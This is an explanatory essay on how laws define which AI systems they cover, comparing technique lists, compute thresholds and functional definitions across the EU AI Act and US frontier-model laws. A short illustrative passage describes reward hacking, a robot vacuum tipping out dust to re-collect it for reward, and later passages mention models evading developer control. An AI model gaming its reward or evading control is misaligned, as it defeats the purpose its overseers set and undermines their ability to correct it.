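# Regulating AI Systems by What They Optimize For Rather Than How They Are Built

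## What a scope definition has to do

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that performs tasks such as recognizing faces, ranking job applicants or writing text. Governments have been passing laws about it since the late 2010s, and each law needs a scope definition, the clause that sets which systems, products or companies the law covers. A company the law doesn't cover has no duties under it, however dangerous its product, while a company it does cover must complete any required audits, tests or reports, even if its product is harmless.

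Drafters have defined which systems a law covers in different ways. Some clauses list methods of building software, such as machine learning, in which a program works out its rules from data instead of a programmer writing them. Some cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Others describe what a system does, such as predicting whether a person will repay a loan or ranking posts by how likely a reader is to click on them. It is an open question whether lawmakers do better to regulate AI systems by how companies build them or by what the systems optimize for.

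Drafters often copy an entire definition from one law into another with quite different aims, and carry over the assumptions behind the original wording without noticing. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislative staff, traces nearly every definition in existing or proposed AI law to one of four texts, the oldest of which is a US defense act of 2018.

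A scope definition is over-inclusive if it covers systems that do not pose the risk the law is meant to reduce, and under-inclusive if it leaves out systems that do. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) reviews one hundred AI policies and laws from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and concludes that a quarter of the jurisdictions use wording that would cover a dollar-store calculator. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) illustrates under-inclusion with an example from the legal scholar Matthew Scherer. A self-driving car that cannot reliably recognize pedestrians does not achieve its goals, so a law that defines AI as a machine that achieves its goals would leave out the car a regulator should worry about most.

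### Schuett's case against the word "AI"

Schuett's paper, first posted in 2019 and revised until its journal publication in 2023, sets six requirements for a legal definition. It should not be over-inclusive, because the principle of proportionality in the EU treaties forbids measures that go further than their purpose needs. It should not be under-inclusive, because a law has to be effective. It should also be precise, so that anyone can tell whether a case falls under it, and understandable to people without expert knowledge. Schuett derives these two requirements from the principle of legal certainty and from the American vagueness doctrine, under which a statute is invalid if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. The last two requirements are good drafting practice. Courts and companies should be able to apply the definition with little effort, using information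 they normally have (practicability), and the definition should survive technical change (flexibility).

Schuett then argues that existing definitions of AI fail the most important requirements on the list. They are over-inclusive because they also cover harmless systems that pursue goals, such as chess programs. They are vague because most of them explain "artificial intelligence" in terms of human intelligence, which has no agreed definition either. Although courts manage with many vague statutory terms, Schuett argues that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that leaving its meaning to judges only changes who has to solve the problem.

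Schuett proposes instead to start from the risk and name its main causes. A cause may be a technique, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. It may also be an application, such as facial recognition, or a capability, such as moving physical objects or making decisions without a human. The table gives Schuett's verdicts, which he admits are subjective.

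| Does the definition meet the requirement? | The term "AI" | Techniques | Applications | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

The second row is "No" in every column. Schuett's remedy is to combine elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that are used by police and built with supervised learning (learning from labeled examples). Schuett recommends this because it reduces over-inclusion. But each condition added with "and" shrinks the set of systems covered, so the remedy can only make under-inclusion worse. The rule would not cover a police force whose supplier used another learning method, even if the force used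 facial recognition in the same way on the same people.

Cavello and colleagues go further than Schuett and advise lawmakers to consider leaving AI out of the text entirely. Discrimination, unsafe products and deceptive practices are all older than AI, and a law can forbid them whatever tool the offender used. Their handbook gives the example of early US telecommunications law, which drafters wrote around voice calls on dedicated circuits and which later had no obvious place for data networks. The advice suits laws that prohibit a harm, but it helps less with duties to test or register a system before anyone is harmed, because the drafter has to describe which systems those duties cover.

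### What researchers and policymakers mean by AI

The people who build AI and the people who write policy about it mean slightly different things by the term. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) reports two 2019 surveys of AI researchers, with 98 and 86 respondents, and compares the answers with 40 policy documents published by governments, companies and non-governmental organizations between 2017 and 2019. It sorts definitions using a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. Some definitions compare machines to people ("does things that require intelligence in humans"), while others, which the textbook calls ideal or rational, are based on how well a system reasons or accomplishes the goals set for it.

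Researchers favored the second kind. Of the 18 who wrote their own definition, 72% gave one of that type, but the sample was small and the two people sorting the answers at first agreed on only 56% of them. The second survey gives stronger evidence because it asked all respondents to choose among ready-made definitions and categories; 65% and 66%, respectively, chose the ideal type. Fifteen of the 40 policy documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. Among the policy definitions, 57% compared AI to human thought or behavior. The word "human" appeared in 62% of them and in 28% of the researchers' definitions.

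Krafft and colleagues argue that comparisons with humans draw attention to hypothetical future machines and away from systems already in use. Chatbots have since made the first point look dated, but the second holds up better. In the first survey, 80% of researchers counted automated license-plate readers as AI, while earlier work by members of the same team had found that city employees did not. An official who expects AI to resemble a person will not think to apply an AI law to a plate reader. Weitzel adds the reverse case of ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that struck many users as intelligent even though its entire script fit on a page and a half.

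The documents Krafft and colleagues read were mostly guidelines and position papers. Weitzel's later collection of adopted policies and laws looks more evenly split, with 36 of the 100 describing AI as mimicking humans and 33 as working toward objectives.

### One loan score, built three ways

Suppose a bank wants to score loan applicants by how likely they are to fall more than 90 days behind on their payments. An analyst could write the formula by hand, adding a few points for a high income and subtracting thirty for two or more late payments.

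It could also use logistic regression, a statistical method that banks have relied on for decades. Here the analyst fixes the shape of the formula and past loans supply the numbers. The estimated probability of default is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where x is the list of facts about the applicant, w holds a weight for each fact and b is a constant. A program searches for the w and b that make the total of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over all past loans as small as possible, with y equal to 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. That total, the loss, is large when the formula was confident and wrong.

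The bank could instead train a neural network on the same loans with the same loss. The network also fits weights, but it learns intermediate features from the raw facts as well, and nobody specifies those features in advance.

A hand-written formula, a regression and a small neural network can all use the same facts to score a loan applicant and lead to the same decision, but the three types of scope definition treat them differently. A technique-based definition, which lists or describes methods, covers the neural network if "machine learning" is on the list. It excludes the hand-written formula, and lawyers can argue about whether it covers the regression. A compute threshold covers none of the three. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. On a rough count, the regression needs about a billion for 150,000 past loans and a small network perhaps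 a trillion, while thresholds in AI laws are set at figures such as 10^25, ten trillion times the network's total. A functional definition describes what a system predicts, optimizes for or brings about, whatever its method. A clause covering "systems that predict whether an applicant will repay, where a lender bases its decision on the prediction" would include all three.

Credit scoring suggests that determining which technique a system uses is not as easy as Schuett thought. For *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), Poretschkin and Tabea Naeven built two credit scorecards from the same public data on 150,000 borrowers. Both used logistic regression as the final step. An algorithm chose which facts the first scorecard would use and how to divide each into brackets, such as income bands, while a person made those choices by hand for the second. The scorecards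 ranked good borrowers above bad ones almost equally well, scoring 0.8517 and 0.8502 on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also gave almost identical points for minor late payments: 8, −13 and −28 in one, and 8, −14 and −29 in the other. But the first rates 3 and the second 1 on Poretschkin's five-step scale of how far data shaped the system, which runs from 0 for fixed rules to 4 for neural networks. On one reading of the European Commission's guidance, that difference makes the first an AI system and leaves the second outside the law.

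Other scholars classify scope definitions differently. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes how a system is built, what it does and how it does it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records definitions based on written description, numeric threshold, context of use, official designation or type of output. Many real clauses combine several of these approaches.

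### Three meanings of "what it optimizes for"

In mathematics, optimizing means choosing, from a set of permitted decisions, the one that maximizes or minimizes some quantity. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum stress in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) that somebody has to choose the quantity, that this choice is a value judgment, and that it can leave out things people care about. In their example, a social media advertiser targets ads to maximize engagement, which may not be best for society.

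What a company wants differs from what its engineers write down, and a trained system can end up doing something different again. For example, a company might build a robot vacuum cleaner to keep floors clean, which is its design aim. The engineers train it by trial and error, with a reward of one point for each gram of dust it picks up. Grams of dust are the written objective, the quantity the developer specified. This already differs from the design aim, because a robot can keep earning points by tipping out its dust and sucking it up again while the house stays dirty. (Researchers call this reward hacking.) If most of the dust in every training home lay under the dining table, the robot may simply have learned to head for tables. In a home where dust gathers in the hallway, it would then keep circling the table and collect very little. Its learned goal, which is what the trained system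 actually pursues, would be something like "get to the table", and pursuing it would neither earn much reward nor keep the floor clean.

Officials can look for a system's design aim in memos, product plans and testimony, and for its written objective in source code and training records. A learned goal is not written down, so finding it means testing or examining the trained system, which is much harder. Describing learned goals adds little for simple systems such as a logistic regression, which takes no actions. But the design aim and written objective can still differ. If a bank uses a regression to predict default, the regression minimizes prediction errors while the bank wants profit, and a borrower who often pays late and owes fees may be quite profitable.

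A law built around what systems optimize for would have to single out a particular objective as the dangerous one. Many existing definitions of AI mention objectives without doing this. The definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that Krafft and colleagues recommend refers to "human-defined objectives", and the EU's AI Act to "explicit or implicit objectives". In both, having some objective helps to classify a system as AI.

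### Three tests for a definition

Schuett's six requirements are a good checklist for a drafter. Three tests are the most useful for comparing families of definitions, and the first is over-inclusion.

The second is how easily a company can escape the definition while carrying on as before. With Poretschkin's scorecards, a bank can move its system down the scale, and lose almost no accuracy, by having an analyst replace the algorithm's brackets with hand-drawn ones. Vague wording makes evasion even easier. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and to publish them. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), the law defines these tools by both technique (machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, AI) and function (classifying or recommending people for jobs). The law also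 applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and companies largely judge for themselves whether theirs do, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an article on the law's shortcomings.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 posted audits and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law also requires. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that posts nothing may have decided that its tool is out of scope. The scope definition is probably not the only reason so few employers posted audits. The researchers also suspect, according to Consumer Reports, that lawyers advise clients to stay silent rather than publish evidence of discrimination. The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December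 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The third test is fit with the harm, or how closely the feature named in the definition correlates with the damage the law is meant to prevent. An applicant whom the bank wrongly turns down is harmed equally whether a formula or a neural network produced the score, so technique is a poor guide to that harm. It may be a better guide to others. Schuett holds that a recruiting system built on simple statistics does not carry the same risks as one built on supervised learning. A rejected applicant can at least read a hand-written formula and point out the error.

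## Defining AI by technique: the EU AI Act

Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, a product must first meet the general definition of an "AI system" in Article 3(1). Its maker's duties then depend mostly on how the product is used. The Act bans a few practices, including some kinds of manipulation, and places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. General-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, have separate rules, which are strictest above a presumptive threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The vast majority of AI systems carry no new duties, as Irina Orssich, a European Commission official who worked on the Act, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues, 2025).

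### The list in the 2021 proposal

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it defined an AI system as software that could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for "human-defined objectives", and whose developer had used at least one technique listed in Annex I. Annex I had three categories. The first was machine learning in all its forms. The second was logic- and knowledge-based methods, in which people write down facts and rules and a program reasons from them. The third covered statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising a probability as evidence comes in), and search and optimization methods, which look through possible solutions for a good one, as a route planner does.

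There is a good case for defining AI by a list of techniques. Developers know which methods they used, and an inspector can confirm them from the source code without arguing about the product's purpose or apparent intelligence. This is why Schuett rated techniques as precise and practicable. A list also lets lawmakers target the cause of a problem. For example, lawmakers who worry that nobody can explain a neural network's decisions can name neural networks in the definition. *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral* (Grady, 2023) similarly argued that the EU should limit its definition to the specific approaches that create significant challenges, because the broad definition penalized technologies that pose no novel risk.

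Patrick Glauner, a German computer scientist who gave evidence to a joint session of German and French parliamentary committees in May 2021, objected that the list of techniques in Annex I covered almost all software. Glauner (2022) points out in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* that even a program that computes the mean of some numbers would have counted as AI, because it uses a statistical procedure. He also noted that the definition covered only "software", so a company that built its AI purely in hardware would have escaped regulation.

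The mean example is a stronger objection to the definition than to the law as a whole. A spreadsheet that averages rainfall figures would have counted as an AI system but carried almost no duties, since averaging rainfall is not a high-risk use. An average would have mattered legally if, say, an employer had used it to rank job applicants, and it isn't obvious that a regulator should ignore that use. Glauner would not fully accept this reply, because he also thought the high-risk categories were too broad. Renda and Engler (2023), in *What's in a name?*, preferred to keep the definition broad and let a dedicated AI Office tailor the Act to individual sectors and uses.

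Poretschkin cites other critics, scholars who feared that a list would miss future techniques and doubted that officials could update it fast enough. In a compromise draft, the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, replaced the annex with two recitals (explanatory paragraphs in a law's preamble). The recitals named machine learning and logic-based methods and counted logistic regression as machine learning. The final text doesn't mention logistic regression and follows the OECD's wording closely.

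### Article 3(1), element by element

Under the final definition, an AI system is "machine-based", has some autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It serves "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers" from its inputs how to produce results, such as forecasts, text or decisions, that can affect the physical or digital world. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), published in February 2025 and formally adopted that July, explain how the European Commission interprets each element. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

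Most of the elements exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers hardware as well as software, which closes Glauner's gap, and also covers quantum computers and even biological systems that compute. A system has enough autonomy if it produces an output by itself, even when a person has to type in all the inputs, so this element excludes only tools that people operate entirely by hand. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may". In *EU*, a note on the guidelines, the law firm Linklaters complains that words like "varying" and "may" make it unclear which elements a system needs.

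The phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" comes closest to the question of what a system optimizes for. The European Commission defines explicit objectives as goals that the developer encodes directly, such as a cost function or a cumulative reward. These are written objectives, like the grams of dust in the robot vacuum cleaner example. Implicit objectives are goals that an observer can deduce from the system's behavior or underlying assumptions. They may arise from the training data or from interaction with the environment, so learned goals appear to count. The Commission separates both kinds of objective from the "intended purpose", which is roughly what the system is designed for. In its example of an office assistant program, the objective is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, and the intended purpose is to help a particular department with its work.

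Under the 2021 wording, a company might have argued that a goal its system had picked up in training was not "human-defined". The final wording removes that argument. But any objective is enough, so people can decide whether the Act applies without finding out which objective a system has.

The definition therefore depends almost entirely on the word "infers". The Commission reads it as mainly about the building phase, so the test is whether the system derived its way of getting from input to output or a programmer specified it. In machine learning, inference usually means running a finished model on a new case, but that meaning would exclude little, because almost any program turns inputs into outputs. Recital 12 of the Act names two families of techniques that make inference possible while building a system, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and excludes systems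 that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons".

The preamble therefore retains two of the three headings of Annex I. Poretschkin describes the final definition as technology-neutral, in the sense that the article lists no methods, but also observes that inference is a structural criterion rather than a purely functional one. The definition can cover a learned credit formula and exclude a hand-written one that produces identical scores. For a regulator, the definition still depends on technique, although the techniques are harder to find.

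The line between AI and ordinary software is stranger for logic-based systems. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although human experts supplied their knowledge, because the program draws its own conclusions from that knowledge. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) concludes that the Act does not cover traditional rule-based programs, however complex or risky, with expert systems as a possible exception. A hospital's diagnostic system would then probably be covered if its two hundred rules were stored as data for a reasoning engine, but probably not if the same rules were written as ordinary if-then code. The guide also reports a scholar's argument that the Act should cover complex rule-based systems anyway, since they can be just as opaque to outsiders.

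### A credit scorecard and the Commission's exclusions

The guidelines exclude four kinds of system, partly in response to the complaints about Annex I. The first is basic data processing, such as filtering a database or computing an average from a survey, so the mean in Glauner's example no longer counts as AI. The second is classical heuristics, which are hand-made rules of thumb, as in a chess program that looks several moves ahead and rates each position by a fixed formula. The third is simple prediction, meaning systems that do no better than a basic statistical rule, such as always forecasting the historical average price. The fourth is systems that improve mathematical optimization. The boundary between these systems and AI is unclear. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques that do count as AI, and the excluded chess program also searches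 ahead.

A bank's scorecard might get its weights from a logistic regression on past loans. Such a scorecard runs on a computer, produces scores without anyone dictating them, and has the explicit objective of minimizing the regression's loss. Its scores influence who gets credit. It also seems to infer, because it learned from examples labeled "repaid" or "defaulted", and the Commission describes supervised learning as learning from labeled examples.

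None of the first three exclusions fits the scorecard well. Its weights come from data, so it is not a hand-made heuristic. In use it only adds up points, which looks like basic data processing, but nobody wrote those points down in advance. As for simple prediction, the most basic rule would give every applicant the average default rate. That rule cannot rank applicants, so it would score 0.5 on the measure where Poretschkin's two scorecards reached 0.85. A lawyer for the bank could still argue that logistic regression is itself a basic statistical rule.

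Under mathematical optimization, the guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods", and give linear and logistic regression as examples. Taken literally, this covers software that runs regressions faster, but not a scorecard, which doesn't speed anything up. The Commission reasons that such models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. But according to Recital 12, the capacity to infer itself goes beyond basic data processing.

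Poretschkin points out both problems and sees two ways to read the passage. If the Commission meant to exclude regression, a system that uses data only to set the numbers in a fixed formula (level 1 on Poretschkin's scale) may be outside the Act. A decision tree, whose branches an algorithm builds from the data (level 3), would be inside. Systems that use data to choose among preset options, such as which facts about an applicant to include (level 2), could be inside or outside. On the other reading, fitting weights to data counts as deriving a model from data, so regression is AI.

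The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and lenders often do it with logistic regression. If the Act's definition of AI excludes regression, one of the standard ways of building a credit-scoring system is exempt from the Act's heaviest duties. Technology's Legal Edge's *How many neurons must a system compute before you can call it* (2025) objects that the guidelines would exclude a simple statistical model but include a neural network doing nearly the same computations, so that a system's status depends on how complex it appears. The objection is fair for cases like credit scoring, but complexity does matter if the aim is to catch decisions that nobody can explain.

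The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The best-known changes concern dates and bans rather than the definition. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendments, duties for the listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, will start 16 months later than planned, in December 2027, and the number of prohibited practices rises from eight to ten. The meaning of "infers" remains uncertain. *What are AI systems?* (Meinel, Baum and colleagues, 2026) finds the term vague when applied to real systems and suggests looking at "limited controllability" instead of technical complexity. *Pinning Down an Octopus* (Tomić and Štimac, 2025) argues that Article 3(1) can establish who has jurisdiction but gives regulators too little to work with. It proposes focusing on the decision model, data and interface that every AI product has.

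### Scoring definitions with VADER

*How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) checks definitions more systematically, against seven premises. VADER stands for "validated as appropriately-defined for regulation". A definition should not favor any market sector or name technology that may become obsolete. It should use unambiguous technical terms and avoid subjective ones such as "cognitive abilities". It should also exclude work from fields outside computing, exclude computing that isn't AI, and include every AI technique. To apply the last three premises, the team compiled example techniques and systems from each of these categories.

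Each definition receives one of three verdicts. It poses a "critical risk" if it favors a sector or includes either kind of non-AI work. Any other failure means "revision needed", and only a definition with no failures is "appropriate for regulation". The team assessed seven definitions, and none passed.

| Definition | Lets in work from outside computing | Lets in computing that isn't AI | Leaves out some AI | Verdict |
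|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Critical risk |
| OECD, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Critical risk |
| US executive order, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Critical risk |
| US Algorithmic Accountability Act (bill), 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Critical risk |
| EU proposal, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No | Critical risk |
| UK AI bill, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Critical risk |
| Brazilian bill 2338, 2023 | No | No | Yes | Revision needed |

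The paper rates the EU's 2021 proposal inconsistently. The summary table shows the milder rating, but the discussion and the scoring rule both put the proposal at "critical risk". The problem is again the third heading of Annex I, where "statistical approaches" and "optimization methods" cover whole branches of mathematics. The Brazilian bill named only machine learning and logic or knowledge representation, which excluded ordinary statistics but also missed other AI techniques such as search.

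Bezerra and colleagues think the OECD's 2023 definition would cover a thermostat or the governor of a steam engine, because both are machines that make decisions affecting a physical environment. They did not score the final Article 3(1), which is close to that definition. Applying the same criticism to the Act seems too harsh, because a thermostat follows a rule that a person fixed, and Recital 12 excludes such systems. The final text is probably less over-inclusive than its OECD model but more ambiguous than it should be, as its treatment of a scorecard shows.

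When a definition has no list of techniques, the paper recommends adding one limited to techniques that only AI uses. This is hard to reconcile with its premise that definitions shouldn't name technologies that may become obsolete. A more basic problem is that VADER measures how well a definition separates AI from everything else, and doesn't measure harm. The US Algorithmic Accountability Act covers computation whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". The paper rates it worst because this wording includes plain statistics and data processing, even though the bill is about automated decisions and, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't directly define AI. Someone turned down by a crude formula would need that breadth for the law to apply to their case.

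### Would firms switch to a worse method?

In March 2022, Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, published an essay in *Wired* entitled "Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI". Bryson wrote it in anger after a 90-minute phone call with a German official who insisted that machine learning was different from regular computer science. In *From Definition to Regulation*, a chapter in the volume by Raue and colleagues, Bryson (2025) grants that the official was right but finds the difference irrelevant. A person who is refused a loan needs enough of an explanation to check that the lender respected their rights, even if the lender's system runs on "clockwork and hamsters". Bryson therefore favors a general definition, and thinks firms that use simple methods would lose little under it because they could easily defend themselves in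 court.

Another argument concerns incentives. If the law attaches costly duties to some methods and exempts others, a firm can save money by doing the same job with an exempt method, and the public may end up with a worse system that nobody oversees. Bryson's statements of this argument vary. *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, a Hertie School notice about the essay, reports her concern that restricting AI to "complex" machine learning could leave systems without oversight. It also quotes her warning that firms and governments might turn to "the second-best system. Or third", but connects this to a definition that is too broad. In the 2025 chapter, Bryson and her co-author Meeri Haataja say they feared that the cost of assessments proposed by the European Parliament would lead people to avoid the AI label and so bring unsafe software into decision-making.

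Firms have an incentive to avoid regulation by switching to a technique that the legal definition doesn't cover. This is easiest when the definition is a narrow list of techniques. A definition as broad as Annex I leaves a firm few alternatives other than doing the work by hand.

Bryson recalls that Haataja put the cost of complying with the Act at very roughly €80,000 to €200,000, whereas a think tank claimed it was €2 million per company per year. Even €80,000 is likely to be more than a company would pay an analyst to redraw a scorecard's income brackets by hand.

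Whether a firm can switch depends on the task. Hand-written rules would not work for face recognition. Simple methods work much better when the input is a short table of facts about a person, and several of the decisions that worry regulators most use this kind of input. Meinel and colleagues use COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, to show that technically simple software can produce high-risk outcomes. They warn that excluding such software invites regulatory arbitrage (rearranging a product so that a rule no longer applies), especially when a rule-based program incorporates results from machine learning. For example, a bank could train a neural network, see which facts most affect its predictions, and have an analyst turn those into a points table.

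The claim that the exempt method will be worse is the weak part of the argument. Poretschkin's hand-bracketed scorecard was almost as accurate as the other, and its simpler construction probably makes it easier to explain. In such a case, the firm's decisions change very little, but the applicant loses the protections required for high-risk systems, such as data quality checks, technical documentation and human oversight. Nobody yet knows how many firms will switch, because the duties they would avoid do not begin until December 2027.

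## Defining AI by training compute: frontier model laws

A list of techniques is little use to a legislature worried about AI-assisted bioweapons or models escaping their developers' control, because the few models that might pose these risks are built with much the same machine learning as thousands of harmless ones. California, New York, Illinois and the EU therefore start their strictest rules for general-purpose models at a set amount of training compute. The American laws call a model above this threshold a "frontier model", a term that loosely means one of the most capable models of its time.

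### Estimating training compute

Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a language model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in the network) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six is the number of operations per weight per token. To predict the next token, the network multiplies a number by the weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weight afterwards takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller costs, and for models that use only part of their network on each token, N is the part in use.

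A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is more than three times the EU threshold of 10^25 and about a third of the US threshold of 10^26. To reach the US threshold, the developer would have to train the same network on about 42 trillion tokens.

A model with 8 billion parameters and the same training text needs a fiftieth of the compute, 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is far below both thresholds. It would still count as a general-purpose model in the EU, because the European Commission's guidelines set that lower threshold at 10^23 FLOP for models that generate text, images or video (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

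The same arithmetic gives a rough training cost. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the small model costs about $1 million to train, the large one about $50 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP about $140 million.

### Where each law draws the line

The EU treats training compute as evidence of capability. The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. As the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains, the developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones. The maker of the 400-billion-parameter model could reasonably try this,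 since better models now exist.

Under California's SB 53, a "foundation model" counts as a frontier model once its training has taken over 10^26 operations, according to AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A foundation model must be trained on broad data, adaptable to many tasks and "designed for generality of output". The definition therefore depends on what a model is designed to do as well as on training compute. A model built only to design proteins would probably fall outside it at any amount of compute, although biological weapons are among the risks the law names.

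SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new frontier model and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

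| Law or bill | Status | Compute line | Company size for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25, rebuttable | No minimum |
| California SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| New York RAISE Act | Amended March 2026, effective January 2027 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year |
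| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Introduced July 2026 | 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; a further tier starts at $5 billion and $10 billion |

New York's original act combined the 10^26 line with a compute cost of more than $100 million. The amendment replaced that test and adopted California's revenue floor, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois also follows California but requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. At the federal level, the Great American AI Act, circulated as a discussion draft in June 2026, used much the same definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The following month, its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which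 was still pending in committee in September.

Because California sets a revenue floor, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing does not count as "large" there. The FRONTIER Act counts spending, which is closer to what matters, but it also requires $50 million in revenue, so the same laboratory would avoid the Act's heavier duties too.

California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. A start-up that only adapts another company's frontier model does not seem to count as a frontier developer, because the law defines one as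 someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold themselves.

Legislators have been reluctant to let officials change these thresholds, although the European Commission can amend its own without a new act of parliament. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the bill's scope, according to a California Legislature analysis. Under the final text, the Department of Technology only makes yearly recommendations to the Legislature, starting in January 2027. New York lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write rules, but the addition that the act specifically mentions concerns reporting and publication, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a Commerce Department official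 raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them.

### Why legislators count compute

AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the standard defense of compute thresholds: a developer can measure compute before releasing a model, compute correlates with capability, and a high threshold exempts small firms.

The strongest of these arguments is that training compute can be measured. A developer chooses the size of the network and the amount of text when it plans a training run, so it can tell before spending anything whether the law will apply. An inspector could check the developer's compute figure against the number of chips it used and how long it ran them. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to favor ones that a developer can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify.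 A threshold such as "trained with more than 10^26 operations" meets those criteria much better than a capability test such as "capable of helping to build a weapon".

A compute threshold is also harder to evade than a list of techniques. A developer that cuts its training run to a tenth and changes nothing else will usually end up with a noticeably worse product, unlike a bank that redraws its scorecard's brackets by hand. At the prices assumed above, a company needs about $140 million to reach the American threshold on its own. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included a similar figure in its definition. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill required both 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million.

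Training compute is only loosely linked to capability. More compute generally produces a better model when the methods stay the same, but capability doesn't jump at 10^26 operations. The Biden administration first used that number in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research finding connects it with catastrophic risk. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the number as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't object to that in principle, since laws often use proxies, but they argue that training compute is becoming a worse one.

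### More models above the line

The Center for Data Innovation reports that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Rijo reports that Epoch had already counted 33 models above the EU's lower threshold by June 2025. The Center concludes that a rule meant for a handful of systems will impose a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

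The projection is less alarming when counted in companies rather than models. Epoch's 33 models came from only 12 developers, and a company that releases five frontier models in a year can use one risk plan for all of them. California's revenue floor further reduces the number of companies with heavy duties.

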